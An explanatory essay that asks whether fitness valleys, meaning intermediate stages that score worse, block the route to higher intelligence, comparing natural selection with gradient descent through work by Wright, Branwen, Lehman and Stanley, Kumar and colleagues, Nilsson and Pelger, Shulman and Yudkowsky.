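# Do fitness valleys block the way to higher intelligence? Evolution, gradient descent and intermediate stages that score worse

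## Landscapes, valleys and the comparison between evolution and training

A fitness valley is a series of intermediate forms between a search's starting form and a better one, all of which score worse than the starting form. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where the search is natural selection and the score is reproductive success. It also applies to artificial neural networks, which engineers train through many small adjustments that lower a measure of error. A search that accepts only improvements cannot enter a valley, so it cannot reach a better form if every route to that form runs through one.

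Researchers disagree about whether higher intelligence lies behind such a valley, in brains or in machines. If it does, a species or a network could improve by small steps for a very long time and never reach it, whereas without a valley the same steps eventually lead there. Human intelligence did evolve, so at least one route exists. It is harder to establish what that route looked like and whether neural network training has an equivalent.

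### Fitness, loss and landscapes

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or of a genotype, the set of gene variants an organism carries. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew fitness as height on a map, where each point is a genotype and similar genotypes lie close together. A map like this, covering every possible genotype, is called a landscape. Wright's landscape had many peaks, and he tried to explain with his shifting balance theory how a population on a low peak could reach a higher one.

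A fitness landscape drawn as a paper map is misleading because it has only two horizontal dimensions. Wright also pictured genotypes as the corners of a many-dimensional cube, where one step along an edge changes one gene. With 1,000 genes that each come in two variants, there are 2^1000 genotypes (roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros), and each has 1,000 immediate neighbours. Peaks can also sink and valleys can fill when a new parasite or a colder climate changes which genotypes do well.

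A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Its loss is the number that measures its error on the training objective; for a language model, this is roughly how badly it predicts the next word of a text. As Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, tell the history, machine-learning researchers took over Wright's landscape and turned it upside down, so that good solutions lie at the bottom. Training then means going downhill. The standard method, gradient descent, works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

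new xᵢ = old xᵢ − α · ∂U/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is one weight, U is the loss, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a sample of the training data for each step, which makes the steps somewhat erratic.

A valley here means a stretch of worse-scoring forms, whichever way the landscape is drawn. On a loss landscape, where lower is better, it appears as a hill, which researchers call a barrier. A plateau is a stretch of intermediate forms that score the same as the starting point. A local optimum is a form that no small change improves, although better forms exist elsewhere. A basin is the region of weights from which gradient descent reaches the same solution, or the same connected set of solutions.

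### A small example

Suppose three designs, A, B and C, score 10, 8 and 15. One change turns A into B, and a second turns B into C. A hill-climbing search that starts at A and accepts only improvements will stay there, because moving to B lowers the score by 2. A is a local optimum, and B is the valley. If B scored 10, it would be a plateau instead. A search that accepts ties could then cross B to reach C, but one that requires strict improvement would still stop at A.

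If the two changes can come in either order, making the second one first gives a fourth design, D, which scores 11. The climber can then go from 10 to 11 to 15 without its score ever falling, even though B still scores 8. To show that a search will get stuck, we would have to find a bad intermediate form on every available route, not just on one.

The number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If C differed from A by ten changes instead of two, there would be 3,628,800 orders in which to make them. But the number of intermediate designs also grows, and any of them may be bad. If D scored 9 instead of 11, the climber would be stuck again despite the second dimension. A climber can also follow a series of gains that leads away from C. More dimensions therefore make a route around a valley more plausible but don't guarantee one. Biologists still dispute whether valleys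 separate the peaks of natural landscapes or whether long ridges of nearly equal fitness connect them.

### Three meanings of "an intermediate stage scores worse"

Claims about valleys on the way to intelligence often run together comparisons of different kinds.

*Later in one training run.* A network may have a higher loss at step 20,000 than at step 10,000 and a lower one at step 30,000. This is the only one of the comparisons that concerns movement across a single loss landscape. A temporary rise does not prove that the network had to climb, because the run may have missed a downhill route. Gradient descent follows only the training loss, so a dip in test results is not a valley for gradient descent if the training loss keeps falling.

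A large, fully trained model may do worse on some test than a small one, while a still larger model does better than both. Networks of different sizes have different numbers of weights and therefore different landscapes, and a training run does not ordinarily move from one to another. If there is a valley here, it is a problem for the people who must decide whether to pay for the next size up. In biology, the corresponding case would be a somewhat larger brain that uses more energy than its extra ability brings in.

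The lower-scoring stage may be a different design or species. A new kind of network, for example, may do worse than the established kind until someone has developed it much further. Gradient descent cannot move from one design to the other, because it only adjusts the weights within a fixed design. Researchers or their programs choose among designs, objectives and training methods in an outer search, separate from any one training run. Evolution has no such division, so a lineage does pass from one design to another, and every intermediate has to survive and reproduce. Living species are a poor substitute for those ancestral intermediates. Humans did not descend from chimpanzees, so the chimpanzee's success or failure does not measure the fitness of any human ancestor.

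Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A loss curve that rises and then falls doesn't suggest that a larger model will perform worse. Even if primates went through a stage of lower fitness as they evolved larger brains, that would not predict the shape of a loss curve.

A development gap is a distance between two levels of ability with no intermediate level whose benefits justify the resources it requires. This is an informal description, not an established technical term, and whether an intermediate level is worthwhile depends on who supplies the resources, a foraging animal or a company with a computing budget. "Unhappy valley" is Gwern Branwen's phrase, from the speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), for the unimpressive systems that would lie between present neural networks and brain-like ones.

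### Evolution beside gradient descent

Evolution and training are different processes, although using the same landscape picture for both suggests that they are versions of one process. Their differences are easiest to see side by side.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genotypes, through mutation and often recombination; over long periods also bodies and brains | The weights of one network, all together; the design stays fixed during a run |
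| What the score measures, and when | The reproductive success of whole organisms, over their lifetimes | The error on training examples, at every step |
| Where the direction of change comes from | Random variation, which differences in reproduction then filter | A slope calculated for every weight |
| How many candidates remain | A population, usually with many different genotypes | One current set of weights |

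In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021) argue for treating evolution and training as equivalent. Learning and selection, they say, both proceed by trial and error and accept or reject the results by some formal criterion, so a loss function can take the place of a fitness function. Their theory starts from the principle that every evolving system has a loss function which falls as the system evolves. This is an assumption, not a finding about organisms, and their own account of biology shows how strong an assumption it is, because selection acts on several levels at once. A cell does best by dividing as fast as it can, while the body that contains it does best by limiting cell division. An ordinary training run has no such conflict because it has only one number to lower.

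"Trial and error" is also only a loose description of gradient descent. Natural selection has to wait for a mutation to arise and then for its bearers to thrive or fail. Gradient descent calculates the best small change directly instead of testing candidates, and its advantage over random changes grows with the number of weights. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. In a network with three weights, a random step has a one in four chance of lying within 60 degrees of the steepest way down, close enough to make at least half the progress of a step of the same length in the steepest direction. With 100 weights, the chance is about one in 20 million, and current networks have billions of weights. About half of all very small random steps still go downhill, but nearly all of those go down only slightly.

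### Where mutation and gradient descent coincide

Despite that difference in efficiency, the two methods can follow the same path under certain conditions, as Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Neuroevolution trains neural networks by mutation and selection, and the paper treats its simplest form, which keeps only one network. At each step, the procedure adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each weight and measures the resulting change in loss, ΔU. If the loss has not risen, it keeps the mutation. If the loss has risen, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. The procedure accepts many harmful mutations when β is low and none when β is infinite.

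As the mutations become very small, the weights move according to

dxᵢ/dt = −(βσ²/2) · ∂U/∂xᵢ + random noise

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. The reason is fairly simple. Close up, a smooth landscape looks like a tilted plane, and every mutation is exactly as likely as its opposite. One of the pair goes downhill and always stays. The other goes uphill and sometimes fails, and the steeper the slope, the more often it fails. Over many steps this imbalance adds up to a drift straight down the slope, although no step of the procedure ever calculates one. At infinite β the drift still points straight downhill, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness.

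Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. One had 90 weights, and another had eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. Single runs of the mutation procedure scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average over many runs (1,000 for the smaller network, 100 for the deeper one) followed that path closely. With larger mutations, the average no longer matched the path, though the networks could still learn. With very large mutations, learning stopped.

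Kucharavy and colleagues reached a related result in a different way. Their procedure tries many random changes and keeps the best one. As the number of tries grows and the permitted size of each change shrinks, the change it keeps approaches the step that SGD would take.

Both results concern mutations of a network's weights, scored by that network's loss. They show that two ways of moving across the same landscape agree, which is no evidence that the landscapes of genotypes and weights have similar shapes. The theorem of Kucharavy and colleagues also assumes a nonzero slope. The slope is zero at a local optimum or on a plateau, which is where the question of valleys arises.

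The proof of Whitelam and colleagues is relevant to valleys because β controls how often the procedure accepts a loss. With infinite β it never does, and they note that nothing guarantees it will reach the best solution. With finite β it will in principle visit every region, given enough time, but the time can be enormous. If the climber in the example above followed this rule, it would accept the drop from 10 to 8 about once in seven tries at β = 1, and about once in 22,000 tries at β = 5.

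The limit excludes large mutations. A mutation that made both changes at once would take the climber straight from A to C, whereas a search confined to tiny steps has to pass through whatever lies between. The procedure also lacks recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, because it has only one network. Kucharavy and colleagues exclude recombination by definition. In the version of the example where B scores 8 and D scores 9, both are worse than A, so a lone climber is stuck, but a B parent and a D parent could have a C child in one generation.

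That requires a population in which A, B and D coexist. Whitelam and colleagues do not model a population, and they state that schemes with communicating populations, or with mutations of a network's structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Kucharavy and colleagues allow a population but assume mutations so rare that each one has time to spread through the population before the next arrives, which leaves little variety at any moment. Natural populations often carry much more variety, including slightly harmful variants that have not yet died out.

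## The view that training for the lowest loss gets stuck

Some researchers suspect that gradient descent makes networks competent quickly and then leaves them where higher intelligence is hard to reach. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen argues that training ends at the nearest adequate solution, far from a much better one. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that a search steered by its progress toward an ambitious goal tends to discard the forms that could have led there. Branwen offers a detailed mechanism but no experiments, while Lehman and Stanley's experiments used very small networks.

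### Memorization as a local optimum

Branwen starts from differences between neural networks and brains. A large language model can repeat a page of text after training on it once, which hardly any human can do, yet it appears to need orders of magnitude more data than a person. He wrote in 2024 that image classifiers still failed on adversarial examples, which are pictures with small deliberate changes that would hardly trouble a human viewer. He explains both differences by a trade-off in which language models use their capacity mostly to memorize while brains use theirs to generalize, with his "unhappy valley" in between.

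On this view, gradient descent produces memorizers because it settles into a nearby minimum. From random weights, the quickest ways to lower the loss are storing examples and learning statistical shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the data but are not the underlying rule. A network that learns addition from ordinary text might store the common sums and use rules of thumb for the rest. Branwen does not call this cheating, since the shortcuts also work on test questions from the same source. But the network fails on unusual problems, such as sums with many more digits than those in its training data.

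A network that carried out true addition would have quite different weights, far away on the landscape. Ordinary training might still reach them after meeting enough rare exceptions that the patchwork of tricks gets wrong, but Branwen expects this to take an impractical amount of data. He uses "stuck" in this sense and does not claim that escape is impossible.

As a shortcut, he proposes training a network far too large for its data, with more than 10 trillion weights, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The learning rate would rise and fall in cycles. The high phases would push the network out of its current minimum, and the low phases would consolidate whatever it found. The idea extrapolates from two effects other researchers have seen in training. Grokking is a late jump from memorizing to generalizing, and the catapult is a temporary rise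 in loss that carries a network to a flatter region.

Such a network would look poor for most of its training. Branwen expects the training loss to spike in each cycle and then fall to a new low, while results on unfamiliar material stay flat for a long time before many skills appear together. The network would also retain few facts because its weights would keep changing, so it would do badly on benchmarks full of common questions. Even a network that had nearly learned true arithmetic might score below one that had memorized as much as possible.

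He thinks people throw the better solution away at this point. Engineers often end a run once its score on held-out examples stops improving (early stopping), and research groups drop methods whose first results disappoint. A run that needed more time would look just like one with a bug or a badly chosen setting.

In Branwen's argument, the spikes in training loss are real climbs on a single landscape, but the long stagnation appears only in the test results, so it is a problem only for the people paying for the run. Branwen also assumes that the landscapes of very large networks contain smooth paths. If they do, a memorizing network may be separated from a generalizing one by a long, nearly level stretch, which is more like a plateau than a valley. His argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of impatient research than of gradient descent.

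He rates the proposal "unlikely" in the header of *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he last revised in May 2025. He found essentially no research on language models of the size he has in mind, or on cyclical learning rates in large language models.

### The useless infant

Branwen argues in a footnote that evolution could produce generalizing intelligence, even if the intermediate stages look unpromising, because natural selection depends on what an organism achieves over its whole life. An infant can be useless as long as the adult makes up for it. He compares this with evolution strategies, algorithms that vary a network's weights at random and score each variant by its overall result. He says they can compete with methods that follow a gradient on problems where the reward comes late.

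In an invented example, a quick-learning animal gathers one unit of food a year more than it needs, from birth to the age of 40. A slow learner needs one unit a year from its parents for 15 years, and then gathers three units a year more than it needs. At the age of 10, the quick learner has a total surplus of 10 units and the slow learner a deficit of 10, so anyone comparing them at that point would reject the slow learner. By the age of 40, the quick learner has a total surplus of 40 units and the slow learner 60.

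The two totals are equal at the age of 30, so slow learning is worse for any species that rarely lives that long. Branwen reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks that this kind of intelligence is "not that hard to evolve" but usually not worth having. Most animals do better with imitation, simple association or inborn behaviour. Robust generalization is worthwhile only where an environment offers enough valuable opportunities that are predictable, but not too predictable. He notes that primates, elephants, whales and dolphins combine intelligence with long childhoods, long lives and few offspring. This is consistent with the calculation above, but it does not show whether long lives made learning worthwhile or intelligence made long lives possible.

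Lifetime scoring lets later gains make up for a bad stretch within one life, but not for one that spans generations. An ancestor with a slightly longer childhood and slightly better adult judgement still had to leave about as many descendants as its rivals, or its genes would have become rarer. When Branwen says that such intelligence is seldom worthwhile, he comes close to describing a development gap, in which the benefits of a little more intelligence don't outweigh its drawbacks.

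The contrast with machine learning is also smaller than it looks. Gradient descent changes a network during its "life", so it corresponds to learning in an animal, while natural selection corresponds to the choice among training methods. A company that ran every candidate method to the end and compared only the finished networks would also be scoring whole lifetimes. The main reason companies don't do this is the expense.

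### Objectives that point the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for longer would not be enough, because the score itself can mislead. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get out, the wearer must first push the fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. An objective is deceptive when its early improvements lead away from its best solution. The search then needs stepping stones, intermediate forms from which it can reach a better one, whatever their own scores. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its gradient gives about how to reach it.

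Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) bred the networks, starting with very simple ones, mutating and recombining them, and gradually adding neurons and connections. In one set of runs, the robots that finished nearest to the goal became parents. Both mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal, and in the harder one the robots had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach it.

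In another set of runs, which used novelty search, the parents were the robots that had finished somewhere new. Novelty search scores a robot by

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where x is the place where the robot stopped, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where others stopped, counting both the current population and an archive of earlier novel robots. For the mazes, "dist" was the squared distance between two stopping places. The score is high in parts of the maze that few robots have reached. It contains no information about the goal, which the program checked only to know when to stop. A third set of runs chose parents at random.

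| Maze and runs per method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by selection for closeness to the goal | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 40 runs | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard, 40 runs | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed, 100 runs | 5 | 2 | no runs reported |

(A later passage of the paper gives 4 instead of the 3 in the middle row.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and selection for closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness worked no better than chance. Populations selected for closeness still ended up in the dead ends even though NEAT protects diversity by making new network structures compete mainly with similar ones.

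The bottom row shows that novelty search depends on surroundings that limit what a robot can do, so that sooner or later only a more capable robot can do something new. With two walls gone, a robot could wander off into empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search also needs a sensible measure of difference. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in opposite corners could now count as the same. A coarse grid that divided the maze into 16 squares did much less harm, making the search about three times slower.

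A harder task gave a similar result. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could, with 50 runs for each method. Selection for distance averaged 2.88 metres, with a best walk of 6.8 metres, while novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, with a best of 13.7 metres. More than 40 percent of the runs that selected for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. This is probably because robots that have just begun to swing their legs tend to fall over at once, so selection for distance discards the swinging that walking requires.

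These are good demonstrations that deception can happen, but they don't show how often it does, because the mazes were designed to be deceptive. The networks were also tiny, averaging between 25 and 273 connections in the finished robots, and both methods used mutation and selection rather than gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better. It doesn't refine a solution once it has found one, and they doubt that it would suit tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like a wall or gravity limits the possible behaviours.

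The maze results also count against Branwen's argument from lifetime scoring. The robots that failed had a lifetime score of sorts, since their fitness depended only on where they stood at the end of a trial, and a detour on the way did not lower it. The search still failed in at least 36 of 40 runs, because the obstacle arose from one generation to the next rather than within a trial. Lehman and Stanley say nature has a different advantage, the lack of a final goal. An organism has to reproduce, but it can do so in countless ways, and one that finds a new way of living escapes some of its competitors. They add that selection may sometimes hinder the growth of complexity, a view they acknowledge is controversial in biology.

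### Pictures nobody set out to find

Picbreeder was a website on which visitors bred pictures. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, it ran for seven years and gathered almost 10,000 images from more than 1,000 users. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a shade or colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more that looked interesting. NEAT then mutated the networks behind the chosen pictures to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed further.

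One lineage of bred pictures led to a convincing skull in 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to breed a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) describe trying to breed a flower or a butterfly as futile. Beginners without a plan often had an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations, usually by continuing from someone else's.

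Woolley and Stanley then turned six Picbreeder images into targets. They ran the same software with the same settings wherever possible, but replaced the human visitor with an automatic procedure that selected pictures for their resemblance to the target. The program recovered the simpler images, with much larger networks than the originals, but never the more complex ones. Since the same algorithm had produced all six, Woolley and Stanley attributed the failure to setting an objective.

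The comparison is uneven because Picbreeder's visitors only had to find some interesting picture, while the program had to find one particular picture that the researchers had picked out afterwards. A second Picbreeder with different visitors would probably not have produced that skull either. The experiment shows that resemblance to a skull is a poor guide to making one, but it doesn't show that open-ended search is a good way to reach a goal chosen in advance, such as building a more intelligent machine. The oversized networks are better evidence, because that search reached its target and still ended with a worse design.

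### One skull, two networks

Gradient descent is much better than NEAT at hitting a target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), including Lehman and Stanley, used it to recreate the Picbreeder images of the skull, a butterfly and an apple. They began with the sparse, irregular network that had evolved to draw the skull, gave it random weights and trained it. All three attempts got stuck in local optima. They then converted the design to a regular network, with every neuron connected to all those in the next layer, that could still carry out exactly the evolved computation. Training ran smoothly in this larger search space. After 100,000 steps, each using every pixel of the image, the network drew a skull that looked identical to the original.

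Judged by its loss, the trained network was not stuck, but it differed internally from the evolved one. Because the only input to these networks is a position in the picture, Kumar and colleagues could draw the activity of every neuron as a small image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons handled the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons showed a patchwork of unrelated patterns that became symmetrical only at the output, and changing a weight just distorted the picture.

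Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of a cheek, separately in different places, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesize that training toward a single fixed objective tends to produce networks like this, and that large language models may have the same defect. Such a model could perform well where it had plenty of examples but generalize badly at the edge of existing knowledge, where examples are scarce.

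They attribute the difference mainly to the order in which things were learned. In the skull's lineage, symmetry arose between generations 20 and 36, long before the skull appeared, and later generations inherited it. Gradient descent reduced the error on both halves of the picture at the same time and learned each half separately. Language models are similarly trained on arithmetic and calculus together, and might develop a makeshift arithmetic for calculus before they have learned arithmetic properly.

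The evolved network and the trained one draw practically the same picture, so they have practically the same loss. "Stuck" can therefore mean that a network that has reached the patchwork gains almost nothing on its objective by tidying it up. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the hypothesis, describes the problem in causal terms, as two representations that match on everything observed but differ under an intervention. Kumar and colleagues expect reorganization to take a lot of resources, if it is possible at all, but they do not report the loss along any route from one skull network to the other, so their results do not show whether a hill separates the two.

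### From a skull to a language model

The skull network was trained on a single picture, which is unusual. Its training didn't make symmetry useful, because there was no second skull to apply it to. A language model meets addition in millions of different settings, which may push it toward one general method. Kumar and colleagues recognize this and suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether the patchwork eventually disappears. In May 2025 they left that experiment for future work.

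People, who tend to like symmetry, also guided the evolved networks by choosing pictures that had it. Those networks grew from very small ones, while the trained network had its full size from the start. The tidy result might therefore come from human taste, gradual growth or the lack of a target. Woolley and Stanley's networks started small too but still came out bloated, which suggests that gradual growth alone is not enough. But their study removed the human visitors and added a target at the same time, so it cannot separate the effect of human taste from that of having no target.

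Kumar and colleagues had suggestive examples from large models, but no demonstration. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed at the same exercise with words. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

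A few prompts like these cannot show what happens inside a model. GPT-4o may have changed the wrong words to keep the sentence grammatical, and pictures of apes' hands may be rare. Studies that looked inside networks give better support. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, which had learned many narrow local rules, and on the language model Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by rough estimation. Neither shows that such patchworks stop a model from improving. GPT-4 may have succeeded with the chickens because it merged its ways of counting or because it covered more cases with separate ones, and its success fits both explanations equally well.

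### Predictions and possible refutations

Branwen proposes a test that would not require a giant model. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 percent of arithmetic problems, train small language models of different sizes with ordinary and with catapult-style methods, and measure how quickly the error on those problems falls as the models grow. That rate matters more than the error at any one size. Suppose the error of the ordinary models falls as N^(−0.1), where N is size relative to the smallest model, and the error of the catapulted models falls as 2 · N^(−0.2). The smallest catapulted model has twice the error of the smallest ordinary one, but the errors are equal at N = 1,024, and beyond that size the catapulted models have the lower error. Researchers should also find a real procedure for addition inside the catapulted models. For image classifiers, Branwen predicts that an unusual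 learning-rate schedule could make even a small network resistant to adversarial examples, a result that few other theories of such examples would imply.

If a wide range of schedules and sizes never changed that rate, his mechanism would lose most of its support. It would also be unnecessary if ordinary training improved just as fast on the hardest problems. One failed run would be weak evidence against the mechanism, because its defenders could always reply that the run needed more time, so a fair test would have to fix the length of the runs beforehand.

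The fractured-representation hypothesis predicts that if two networks have equal benchmark scores, the more fractured one will learn new things more slowly. If they learned equally fast, the fracturing would be harmless. The experiment with many skulls could also count against the hypothesis, if ordinary gradient descent found the symmetry once it had enough examples. In a language model, researchers could check whether the same internal mechanism counts both pencils and chickens.

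The broad claim about ambitious objectives is the hardest to refute. Every ability a network gains while its loss falls steadily is evidence against the claim, but the next ability could always be one that steadily lowering the loss doesn't lead to. Progress in AI as a whole is a poor test because researchers keep changing designs, data and objectives, and they often build on results that others obtained for another purpose. They are collecting stepping stones, much as Picbreeder's visitors did. A clear counterexample would be a network that reached an ambitious goal by training on one fixed objective.

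## The view that every step toward intelligence pays

The opposite view is that higher intelligence can be reached without passing through worse forms. On this account, brains grew whenever the benefits of a little more intelligence outweighed the drawbacks. Neural networks also improve steadily as they grow, so a search that accepts only improvements can reach higher intelligence. Charles Darwin used the same argument to explain how natural selection could have produced the eye.

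### The eye and the wheel

In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin conceded that the idea of natural selection forming an organ as perfect as the eye was enough to stagger anyone. But he saw no logical obstacle if a long series of forms led up to the organ, "each good for its possessor". He also warned against concluding that intermediate forms never existed just because none are known.

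In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger turned this reply into a calculation. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue with a protective outer layer, a layer of receptor cells and a layer of pigment. In their model the patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms where the tissue becomes denser with protein. Each step slightly changes a length, a width or the protein density, and the model keeps the changes that improve the calculated image.

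Turning the light-sensitive patch into a camera-type eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto the receptors, as in humans, is equivalent to about 1,830 successive changes of 1 percent each. Nilsson and Pelger assumed that a feature could change by only 0.005 percent per generation, so the process would take about 364,000 generations. For an animal that breeds once a year, that is less than 400,000 years, a short time in geological terms.

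*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work was a theoretical model, although people often call it a simulation. Nilsson and Pelger laid out a plausible sequence and calculated how long selection would need to follow it, without simulating animals that competed or reproduced. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for rerunning the calculation with other settings. Preliminary results support the estimate, though the model may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry and leaves out the nerves and brain that would use the sharper image.

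The model therefore shows that at least one route to the eye has no valley, if a sharper image always helps an animal reproduce. That seems reasonable for eyes, but not every useful structure has such a route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a freely rotating wheel in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Such wheels are very efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes the cell's main energy carrier. Yet evolution has produced them only a handful of times, because useful intermediate forms are hard to find, especially for an organ that has to grow from tissue. Darwin's reply works only if the intermediate forms help their owners reproduce, so its defenders have to show that this holds for intelligence.

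### Why large brains are rare

Large brains are rare, which they would not be if more intelligence always improved an animal's fitness. Carl Shulman, who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on AI, argues in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that they are rare because of the resources a brain needs and the way most animals live. A brain takes energy that could go to muscles or the immune system, and it needs time to learn before it is much use. Whether a larger brain is worth that energy and time depends on how long the animal is likely to live and what it can do with a good idea.

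Shulman's example is a small mammal or lizard with a 50 percent chance of dying every few months. If we take the interval as three months, half of the animals that learn for 3 months survive to use what they learned. Of those that learn for 30 months, only (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, survive. Each survivor of the longer childhood would have to leave 512 times as many offspring as a survivor of the shorter one to break even.

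Suppose a larger animal has only a 2 percent chance of dying each year. About 74 percent of its young will survive a 15-year childhood. If we ignore the food they need and the delay in breeding, the survivors need to leave only about a third more offspring to make up for the deaths. The same improvement in learning can therefore raise an ape's fitness even when it would drastically lower a lizard's.

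A good idea is also less useful to an animal without hands. In a 2021 written discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman tried to estimate how much less. He said that intelligence correlates with job success at about 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, 0.4 for less complex jobs and 0.2 for simple manual work. If the figure for an elephant or orca were 0.1 or 0.05, intelligence would bring it four to ten times less fitness. These animal figures are guesses, and Shulman himself noted, as a point against them, that elephants weigh about 40 times as much as humans and orcas more than 60 times, so they can feed a large brain with a much smaller share of their energy. He leaned toward his account of brain evolution but said that the explanations were still not fully satisfying without more detailed genetic evidence.

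Primates had another advantage in that they could add neurons with a much smaller increase in brain mass than rodents. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates how many neurons a brain contained by dissolving it and counting the cell nuclei. In the figures Shulman takes from her, brain mass grows in proportion to n^1.6 in rodents, where n is the number of neurons, but only to about n^1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's brain 40 times heavier and a primate's only about 13 times heavier. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76 grams, yet the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex. The human brain broadly fits the primate pattern, so Shulman describes it as a scaled-up primate brain that also gets an unusually long time to learn.

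Social learning then made each increase in brain size more useful. Chimpanzees and other primates invent techniques, such as fishing for termites with sticks, but they don't actively teach them and easily lose them. Small human populations can lose techniques too, as the people of Tasmania lost some of their ways of fishing. Shulman thinks that our ancestors began to gain skills faster than they lost them. Children then had more to learn, so larger brains and longer childhoods became more beneficial.

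This part of the argument is compatible with a development gap. If culture builds up only once a group learns faster than it forgets, ancestors just below that point may have gained little from being slightly better learners. Shulman replies that intelligence was already useful in other ways, such as remembering who had returned a favour and who was dangerous. Social animals have larger brains on average, which fits this. But the rarity of high intelligence isn't evidence for either side, because most lineages would stop early whether the drawbacks of further intelligence outweighed its benefits or a gap lay ahead.

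Shulman's conclusion about AI depends less on how our ancestors crossed the valley. Neural networks face no predators while they train, and doubling their training roughly doubles its cost, whereas doubling the lizard's childhood from 15 to 30 months divides the number of survivors by 32. Networks are also developed in an economy that pays for software engineering and other mental work. If the large drawbacks of greater intelligence held other animals back, the same obstacle need not stop machines.

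### The evidence from sustained selection

Yudkowsky bases his argument on the fact that the brains of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) kept growing. In a species near equilibrium, a little extra energy should add about as much fitness when used by the brain as when used by the immune system, because otherwise selection would shift energy from one to the other. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent, and further thinking had little value, the brain would shrink and the saved energy would go elsewhere.

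Hominid brains grew instead, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring raised the return on additional brain tissue, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. In a post introducing the paper, he adds that the growth is not direct evidence of how much intelligence a larger brain provides.

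He supports the inference with a standard result from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, then

chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 · ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. With an advantage of 0.01 percent, the chance falls to one in 5,000 and the time rises to about 184,000 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from chimpanzees, by Yudkowsky's count. Improvements that barely paid could hardly have accumulated in that time, so he concludes that the successful ones brought substantial advantages throughout.

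Mutations that depend on one another slow the process further. If mutation B helps only an animal that already has A, selection can't favour B until A has become common. A usually becomes common by being useful on its own, which is Darwin's condition applied to genes. A complicated organ can evolve this way even if the finished organ fails when any one part is missing.

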